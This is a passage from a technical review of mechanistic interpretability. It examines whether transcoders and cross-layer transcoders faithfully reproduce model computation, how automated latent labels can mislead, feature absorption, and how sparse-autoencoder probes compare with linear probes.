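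The match is exact because the errors are added back, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the move to transcoders was a more radical change than researchers realised. An SAE describes what an activation contains, and "when one models representation, much can be forgiven". Latents that are clear and rebuild the activation won't mislead anyone about its contents, even if they are awkward for following the computation. A transcoder replaces the computation itself. It can have clear latents and accurate outputs but produce those outputs by a different method, just as two programs can sort a list with different algorithms. It may then give wrong outputs on unusual inputs.

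Olah also points out that this problem is limited because a per-layer transcoder has to match the model after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably be running the same algorithm. But a transcoder can still go wrong within a single layer.

### A latent for one data point

Olah's example is a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

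yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For each number xᵢ in a list, the original network has one neuron that handles positive values and another that handles negative ones. When the inputs are random lists, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that is active on p and writes p to the output. The latents for the first three numbers shifted so they were no longer active on p. The original network has nothing like this new latent, since it processes the numbers in p separately.

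A simple latent of this kind adds p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to the output. On p, the ReLU gives 1, so the output is correct with one active latent instead of three, and the transcoder avoids the penalty on two latents every time p occurs. This fits Olah's finding that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty determines whether such latents form. Looking at the latent wouldn't reveal the mistake, because real models memorise some of their data, and for those models a latent like this would be correct.

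The mistake shows up when the input changes slightly. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original network outputs (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three numbers, while the memorised latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input, shows this difference. For the first three numbers at p, the original network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised latent's has ones everywhere. The two Jacobians differ in six entries even though the outputs at p are identical.

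Olah therefore added a penalty for this difference:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating both Jacobians in full would take a lot of compute, but multiplying them by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the right penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised latent, but the latents for the three numbers were still slightly inaccurate.

Matching the Jacobian may not work as neatly in a language model. A transcoder could achieve the match artificially with latents that have very large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian while barely reducing sparsity. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable under superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains small contributions from those other features, which a good explanation should leave out.

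### A skipped step

CLTs have more freedom than per-layer transcoders because one latent can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the danger with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), u₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1), u₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), u₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

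and the second layer computes the answer

v = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ − 1)

If exactly one of a and b is true, either u₁ or u₂ is 1. The same goes for c and d, so v is 1 only when both XORs hold.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but all eight of its active latents were in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four handled cases where one of the XORs is false. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the answer comes straight from a, b, c and d. In the original network, the answer depends entirely on the second layer reading u₁ to u₄, and cutting that connection destroys it. A per-layer transcoder reproduced this step, with second-layer latents that read only those four values.

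The sparsity penalty explains the difference. In Anthropic's version, latent i costs

λ · tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · fᵢ)

where fᵢ is its strength and Dᵢ is all of its output directions joined into one long vector. If a latent writes with length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length √N, so 16 layers count only four times as much as one. The tanh function also levels off near 1, which makes the extra layers cheaper still. Suppose a latent that writes to one layer has c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · fᵢ = 2 and so costs 0.964 (with λ = 1). Letting it write equally strongly to a second layer raises the cost to 0.993. A separate latent for the second layer would add another 0.964. In a TopK design, which only limits the number of active latents, the extra direction is completely free.

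### Does it matter if the answers agree?

When the researchers first posted this result online, a commenter asked them to find inputs on which the CLT and the original network give different answers, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The commenter cared about unfaithfulness only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models might multiply numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same answer on every input but have different circuits.

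The Boolean network itself provides an example. Keep the first layer as it is, but compute the answer directly from the inputs with four more latents:

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3), ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

Their sum equals v for all inputs between −1 and 1, not just the 16 used in training. Let s be the distance between a and b, and t the distance between c and d. Neither can exceed 2, so both methods give s + t − 3 if this is positive and 0 otherwise. (The trained CLT may behave differently on inputs outside its training set.) Testing new inputs in this range would therefore never reveal the shortcut, but an intervention does. When a and c are true and b and d are false, setting u₁ to zero changes the original network's answer from 1 to 0, while the shortcut still gives 1.

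So the commenter's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict a model's answers, but too weak for someone who wants to block a step in the model's reasoning, or to find out whether the model calculates an intermediate result or recalls the answer. If edits to the model's internal state count as new inputs, the two positions are nearly the same.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

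If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, their early layers should account for too much of the computation. The same researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly.

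They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B on memorised text, hand-written prompts and random sentences. With a public CLT, nearly all the contributions to the model's top answer came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope, the contributions built up steadily from layer to layer.

This evidence is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models. Even a CLT that works as intended should put more weight on early layers. If a model computes a feature early and only strengthens it later, a single early latent is a fair summary. To distinguish that from a skipped step, a researcher would have to cut the connection between the layers and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

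In one case study, Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had one group of latents for words about selling and another for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering with them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT had no counterpart to these latents, and its graph suggested that the model simply recalls the next word from memory. The steering results favour the per-layer transcoders' account, but they show only that the verb latents can change the output. The model might still rely on memory, in which case the per-layer transcoders would have added a step that the model doesn't need.

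Ameisen and colleagues had already reported a similar discrepancy. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced to latents in layer 1. In the longer chain, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforced each other. The CLT graph does not show this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful, as the researchers point out.

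### How Anthropic tested its graphs

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with the largest CLT they had trained for it, which had 10 million latents. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since they were ones the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues still gave a figure of about 50% in November 2026. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 600 million parameters, but its prompts come from the particular tasks it studies, so the two figures aren't comparable. Even high agreement wouldn't show that a CLT follows the model's own steps, since the CLT for the Boolean network agreed with the original on every input.

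Attribution graphs also contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. They have no incoming arrows, so a path that reaches one can't be traced back any further. In a representative graph, 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt with a CLT, compared with 37% with per-layer transcoders. But this score favours short paths. In another example, Ameisen and colleagues give average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the influence passes through latents at each step, about 60% survives 2.3 steps and 44% survives 3.7. A CLT can therefore score higher by skipping steps. On a measure that gives partial credit, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders.

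Interventions are a better test. The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit was wrong, as we would expect if the paths were separate. But suppressing the latents for 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents at once and picked the layers where the effect was largest, so these experiments support the outline of a graph better than its details.

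They tested the details of the graphs for 20 prompts by removing every latent in them, one at a time. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when the first was removed. Some of this agreement is nearly automatic because, with attention held fixed, a direct arrow describes a linear effect that the intervention more or less has to reproduce. Predicting effects that pass through intermediate latents is a stronger test of the graph.

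In a broader comparison, the researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries were, if anything, slightly less faithful. The graphs therefore predict the next few steps reasonably well, but distant effects much less well.

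Both models in this comparison used fixed attention patterns, so the comparison doesn't test how the model computes those patterns. Sometimes that computation is the most important step. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The attribution graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it.

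### Comparisons with known mechanisms

Researchers can check a CLT more directly where they already know how the model works. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien partly worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some MLP neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 latents on this model to see whether it would find the same mechanism. The resulting replacement model predicted 59% of tokens correctly. The researchers selected latents using the 1711 sentence, then calculated how each one affected the possible answers for other starting years.

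Many of the latents were relevant, but their roles differed from those of the known neurons. The most influential latent for the answer "18" mostly promoted numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Another had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One influential latent promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire thought that the narrow latents looked more like entries in a lookup table than the known neurons did. Selecting latents with a single sentence may have favoured narrow ones, and measuring each latent alone leaves out how they combine. The CLT found relevant parts without the laborious experiments of the original study, but someone who had only its graph would probably describe the mechanism differently.

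Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the comparison more exact by building a small language model whose units are known. They trained it on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, so each MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors, which is the form a transcoder assumes. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, giving both the correct size and number of active latents.

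The transcoder reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly, with a normalised error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. But its latents matched the layer's neurons only roughly. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the nearest latent's was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, so training on the computation clearly helped.

### Attempts at more faithful replacements

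The most direct remedy for skipped steps is to penalize CLT latents separately for each layer they write to, so that writing to 16 layers incurs 16 times the penalty of writing to one. The researchers who built the Boolean network considered this the most promising option but had not tried it. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

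Olah's comparison of Jacobians can also measure faithfulness in real models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a transcoder with 47 active latents can respond to changes in at most 47 independent directions. If the MLP responded equally to 500, the best possible transcoder would score √(47/500), or about 0.31. But this limit doesn't explain why nearly all of the match came from latents that closely resemble single neurons, while the remaining latents scored only about 0.05 on their own. In two public CLTs, latents that wrote more to later layers also tended to resemble neurons less. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that these long-range connections are unfaithful.

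Anthropic's proposed alternative removes the limit on directions. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace the MLP with a set of small linear maps, of which only a few are active at a time:

ŷ = g₁(x)M₁x + g₂(x)M₂x + … + gₘ(x)Mₘx

Here gᵢ(x) determines whether map i is active and how strongly. A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, while a map's output depends on its input. One map could therefore handle many related inputs that would each need their own latent in a transcoder. In the 18-layer model, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. Transcoders also seemed to become less faithful as they grew, while the mixtures were more stable. However, the mixtures' graphs are harder to read, and some maps have no clear role. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*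 (2025) proposes a similar design and reports that it reconstructs more accurately than transcoders at the same sparsity.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* trains dictionaries so that each of a component's output latents depends on only a few of its input latents. This should make circuits simpler, but it assumes that the model's computation is sparse, as well as its activations. If the model's own steps combine many variables at once, the method could produce circuits that are simpler than those steps.

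Other researchers train the replacement on its effects. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a "bridging loss" that helps the adapters' outputs work with the layers that follow. Adapters trained without it still reconstructed activations accurately, but swapping them in changed the model's predictions more, especially in the final layers. The loss makes the adapters better replacements, but good predictions are then no longer an independent check on them. The same is true of the dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues trained to keep the KL divergence low. Interventions not used in training would be a fairer test.

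## What can a label hide about what a latent contributes?

People interpret a circuit by reading the labels on its latents. If a label is wrong, the explanation is wrong too, even when the latent plays exactly the role the circuit assigns it. For example, the account of how Claude 3 Sonnet got from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento depends on the "California" latent representing California.

### How researchers make and score labels

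Dictionaries have too many latents to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record where each latent is active. They then give a second language model, the explainer, a few of these passages, mainly those with the strongest activations, and ask it to describe the latent. The description is typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The website Neuronpedia publishes such labels for many open SAEs.

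There is no list of correct labels for latents, and *DECODE* (2026) points out that different explainers often contradict each other about the same latent. Researchers therefore test whether a label predicts the latent's activity on new text. In detection scoring, a language model acting as judge reads the label and a passage, then decides whether the passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. In simulation, the judge estimates how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the real activations.

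In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer received up to ten of a latent's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its range. The judge then received up to 50 other passages that activated the latent and 50 random ones that didn't. Two language models each wrote labels and tested only the other's.

### Labels that are too broad

A label can score well on such a test even if it is nearly always wrong in ordinary text. Suppose a judge using the label picks out 95% of the tokens on which the latent is active (95% sensitivity) and rejects 95% of the others (95% specificity). If half the test examples activate the latent, 95% of the judge's positive predictions are right.

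Now suppose the latent is active on 0.1% of ordinary tokens. Out of a million tokens, it is active on 1,000 and inactive on 999,000. The judge correctly picks 950 of the active tokens but also wrongly picks 49,950 of the inactive ones, so only about 2% of its positive predictions are right. For half of them to be right, it would need a specificity of about 99.9%. A test with 50 inactive examples can't measure specificity that precisely. If a label led the judge to wrongly pick 1% of inactive tokens, ten times the 0.1% limit, the judge would still make no errors on the 50 examples about 60% of the time.

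Testing on a random sample of ordinary text has the opposite problem. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a latent that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A sample of 1,000 tokens would probably contain neither. Any label that led the judge to answer "inactive" every time would then look perfect, including one that mentioned only Socrates.

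*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of overly broad labels. Neuronpedia had labelled one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. It responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own labelling method, so they aren't evidence of how common such mistakes are.

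Yes-or-no tests also don't measure how strongly a latent is active. Zhang and Wang gave the judge three passages with low, medium and high activation and asked it to rank them using only the label. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. To check the method, they used 80 artificial latents and compared a correct description of each with one that swapped the causes of medium and high activation. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents, but on yes-or-no scoring for at most 22.

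They then applied the ranking test to latents from more than 600 SAEs. For the quarter of latents that accounted for the largest share of total activation strength, the judge got the order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it wasn't clear in two of the seven SAE designs. But the judge did worse on the latents with the largest strengths, which are the ones people are most likely to look at when they explain an activation.

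### Texts that fit but leave the latent silent

A latent can also fail to activate on texts that seem to be exactly what it responds to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such cases without using labels, so that a bad label couldn't explain them. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that activated the latent its sensitivity, since the measure treats the latent as a detector of whatever its examples have in common.

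In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity, the share of new passages on which a latent was active, was only weakly correlated with the interpretability score, at 0.24.

To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals. The reviewers didn't know which passages had activated the latent. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate it as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it. The latents therefore seem to miss cases for reasons that people can't see in the text.

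These rates may not hold for the whole dictionary. The researchers sampled 10,000 latents but kept only 2,061, leaving out those too rare to give 15 examples and many that were no longer active when their examples were shortened. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. In early trials, adding automated labels to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

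### Absorption

One cause of these gaps is absorption, in which a specific latent contributes what a general one otherwise would. The small experiments described earlier showed this for "short" and "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* also proves that optimizing for sparsity favors absorption.

Suppose "animal" has direction a and "elephant" has direction e, both of length 1 and at right angles. A mention of a cat gives the activation a, while a mention of an elephant gives a + e, since every elephant is an animal. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the amount of the "animal" direction that has moved into the elephant latent:

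animal latent: strength ReLU((a − δe) · x), direction a

elephant latent: strength ReLU(e · x), direction e + δa

| Text mentions | Activation | Animal latent | Elephant latent | Reconstruction | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | a | 1 | 0 | a | 1 |
| An elephant | a + e | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)a + (e + δa) = a + e | 2 − δ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, but the total strength on elephants falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. If elephants come up on a share p of tokens, full absorption lowers the average L1 penalty by λp. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the animal latent doesn't activate on elephants. In the proof, the elephant latent's direction can grow longer than 1, which most SAE designs don't allow. But training still favours absorption if the length is fixed at 1, because the total then falls from 2 to about 1.41. Training a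 TopK SAE creates a similar pressure, since full absorption frees one of its limited number of active latents.

Both labels are now misleading. The animal latent responds to animals other than elephants, but its strongest examples are about cats and dogs, which give an explainer no reason to mention the exception. The elephant latent also contributes "animal", but its activating examples can't reveal this because they are all about elephants.

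The overlap doesn't have to be perfect. In a small experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general latent was still active, but at only about two thirds of its usual strength.

The researchers looked for absorption in real models using the first letters of words, because they could check the right answer for every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read each word's first letter from the activations. For each letter, they found the latent whose encoder weights best matched the probe. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs did as well as the probes at identifying first letters. In the sparsest SAEs, the latents were usually right when active but missed many words, while in the least sparse ones they caught most words but had more false alarms.

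One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on many words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But the "short" latent was about five times as active as the first latent normally is, so it added roughly as much of the probe's direction.

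The model also used that direction. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the answer S far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, removing what was left no longer had a significant effect. The label "the word short" correctly describes when the latent is active, but it leaves out the part of the latent's contribution that mattered for this answer.

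*A is for Absorption* reports the same problem in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and finds it more often in larger and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes their place. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, since a word's first letter never changes. A concept such as deception has looser links to more specific ones, so partial absorption may be more common there.

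### Shared labels and shared contributions

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its latent, because it fits other latents equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels between them. About 82% of them shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". On average, knowing a latent's label still left as much uncertainty about which latent it was as a choice among about seven.

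Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. Marks and colleagues were mainly studying subject–verb agreement, so many of their latents were bound to concern plural nouns. The 101 latents also came from 18 places in two models, and the same concept could reasonably appear in each. But some shared labels hid real differences. The annotators noted separately that certain "plural nouns" latents were active mainly in algebra and others in scientific text.

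McCann expects automated labels to overlap even more but did not test this. In one sample, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found 111 different automated descriptions on Neuronpedia for 113 latents. Different wording doesn't guarantee that a label picks out the right latent, since two labels can differ in wording but mean the same thing, such as "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural".

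A better test would compare a latent directly with its closest neighbours. McCann proposes giving the judge two passages, one that activates only the latent and one that activates only a similar latent, and asking which fits the label better. A label that describes both latents equally well would score about 0.5, however well it did in ordinary detection scoring.

Conversely, different labels can hide that two latents contribute nearly the same thing. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, yet their directions had a similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction where neither latent was naturally active raised the model's score for the same target word, by 0.56 for the first and 0.61 for the second. The two patterns of effects had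 a similarity of 0.94.

### What activates a latent and what it does

The usual labels describe what activates a latent, which can differ from what the latent does to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active mainly on text about business and competition but makes words about war more likely. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

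They tried two ways of labelling latents by their effects. The first works out which tokens a latent's direction would make more likely if it skipped the model's remaining layers. The second amplifies the latent during a run and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, the explainer writes a label from the resulting list of tokens.

To test these labels, the researchers amplified a latent while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge then used the latent's label to distinguish the resulting texts from two other sets, which came from amplifying random latents. For latents in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on activating text and 55 to 57% of the time with labels based on effects, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on activating text were generally better at predicting when latents were active, and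 labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests. In 41 cases, the labels were similar. In 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23, the effect was a more general version of what activated the latent. In the remaining 13, the labels had no clear connection.

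Labels based on a latent's effects also have limits. They can describe only effects that show up as words, so they may miss a latent that tracks a token's position. They also work less well for the many latents that don't push the output in a consistent direction.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of the listed tokens. In Gemma-2, latents in early layers tended to have high input scores and latents in late layers high output scores, while those in middle layers scored low on both.

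For example, one latent in layer 8 activated strongly on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, had an input score of zero, but amplifying it by the right amount made the model write fluently about someone's hair. A researcher who looked only at activating text would have chosen the wrong latent for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are often not the most effective for steering towards it.

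Arad and colleagues report that steering is two to three times as effective when latents with low output scores are left out, but that figure comes from comparing their results on a public benchmark with an earlier study's. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, a factor of 1.2. The filter helps by discarding latents and doesn't make their labels more accurate.

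### Latents for "reasoning"

Labels for abstract abilities are especially easy to get wrong, because texts that show the ability also tend to share certain phrases. Researchers often look for reasoning latents by comparing each latent's activity on worked solutions with its activity on ordinary text. A latent for reasoning would stand out in this comparison, but so would a latent for the word "wait", because worked solutions use that word more often.

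In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into web text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90% of the latents became significantly more active, counting small increases. In the 14 combinations that the study describes in most detail, the increase was large for 23 to 66% of the latents.

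The researchers tested 248 of the remaining latents more rigorously. They used a language model to generate a hypothesis about what each latent responded to, then search for exceptions in up to ten rounds. The model tried to write text without reasoning that activated the latent to at least half its maximum, and to paraphrase reasoning text so that the latent barely activated. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

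Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity encourages this. Suppose a reasoning text adds a fixed cue of strength 1 to the activation, along with content of the same total length spread evenly over 100 directions at right angles, so that each has strength 0.1. If a dictionary has all 101 directions and chooses strengths to minimize squared error plus an L1 penalty, the best strength for each direction is

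strength = max(true strength − λ/2, 0)

With λ = 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.9 and the content disappears. This case is idealised because a real SAE could learn other directions that capture some of the content.

The result is strong evidence that a latent shouldn't be labeled "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text. It is weaker evidence about whether any latents represent reasoning. A determined search can probably find exceptions to almost any label, so it would help to know how latents with undisputed labels do on the same test. The model might also represent reasoning across many latents, as the researchers acknowledge. Steering with the top-ranked latents didn't improve the model's reasoning, but steering with one of them cut its accuracy on difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. These latents can therefore affect the model's answers, even if "reasoning"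 is the wrong label for them.

### Labels on new kinds of text

A label describes the text given to the explainer and may not hold elsewhere. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested this with Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so researchers can change the script without changing the words. Some latents tracked the same meaning across scripts, languages and rewordings, but their labels missed cases in Serbian at up to four times the baseline rate within a language, and nothing in the labels indicated where they would fail.

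Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite an earlier case in which researchers identified a feature for refusing requests in chat transcripts, but it didn't carry over to web text. The choice of text also affects which latents seem inactive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts based on the words those latents promote. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents.

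Labels from general text can also be uninformative about a specific task. In the study of automated judges, researchers selected latents whose activity tracked the quality of a summary, but the published labels were mostly about numbers, code or unrelated topics. These latents may have a role in judging summaries that their labels leave out, or they may only happen to correlate with quality in this dataset, in which case the labels could be right.

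### What a label has to predict

Many labels predict a latent's activity well. About two thirds of the latents that Tian and colleagues tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, and 94% of those were active on more than half of the new passages. In the experiments with computer code in Claude 3 Sonnet, labels based on activating text also predicted the effects of steering.

Harder tests can improve labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that search for counterexamples to a label and revise it accordingly. They consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts which new passages do and don't activate the latent. For stronger support, it should also pass tests with hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but shouldn't activate the latent, and distinguish the latent from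 similar ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a version of this test, using passages that activate a latent with a similar direction but not the one being tested.

A label that predicts a latent's activity shows only that the latent tracks something in the text, which can happen even in a model with random weights. The claim being made about the latent determines what else the label must predict. Suppose a company monitors its model with a latent labelled "harmful requests". If the latent's activity is meant to show that a request is harmful, it should rarely activate on harmless requests in ordinary use, including borderline ones such as questions about the history of poisoning. Because harmful requests are rare, false alarms could far outnumber real cases even if the false-alarm rate is low.

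If an inactive latent is supposed to show that a request is safe, the latent has to activate on almost all harmful requests, including ones in other languages or with unusual wording. This is much harder to establish from activating examples, because they don't include the harmful requests that the latent misses.

To claim that the model refused because of this latent, we have to predict that removing the latent would make refusal less likely. Testing that prediction requires the same controls as any other ablation. The obvious label for the "short" latent, "the word short", would fail this kind of test. It predicts when the latent is active, but it doesn't predict that removing the latent would affect the model's ability to identify the word's first letter as S.

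## Do features tell us more than probes, neurons or plain-language descriptions?

If a dictionary's latents are the model's own variables, they should help where simpler tools struggle. For instance, someone building a monitor for harmful requests should need only a few examples to find the right latent, and the monitor should keep working on new kinds of request. Comparing dictionaries with simpler tools is therefore another way to test whether latents are the model's own variables, although a latent can be useful without being one.

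The usual rival is a linear probe, which scores an activation x as w · x, with weights w learned from examples with and without the concept. An SAE probe does the same with latent strengths. Applying a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction gives

w · x̂ = w · b + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + fₘ(w · dₘ)

which is a weighted sum of latent strengths plus a constant. A classifier that can use every latent can therefore match any linear probe on the reconstruction. If it still does worse than a probe on the original activation, either the reconstruction error contained something useful or there were too few examples to find good weights for so many latents. A classifier limited to one latent can also fail because no single latent matches the concept.

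### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes in four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, mislabelled examples, and test text unlike the training text. These conditions should favour a good dictionary, because choosing among ready-made concepts takes less data than learning a direction from scratch. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't reliably improve the results.

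Some of the more favourable findings depend on a weak baseline. One study of Gemma models compared SAE classifiers with a probe that read only the last token's activation. A classifier that pools latents over a whole text has more information than such a probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the SAE's apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues added ordinary probes that also pooled across tokens, but they caution that pooling can't fully explain the disagreement, since both studies examined it.

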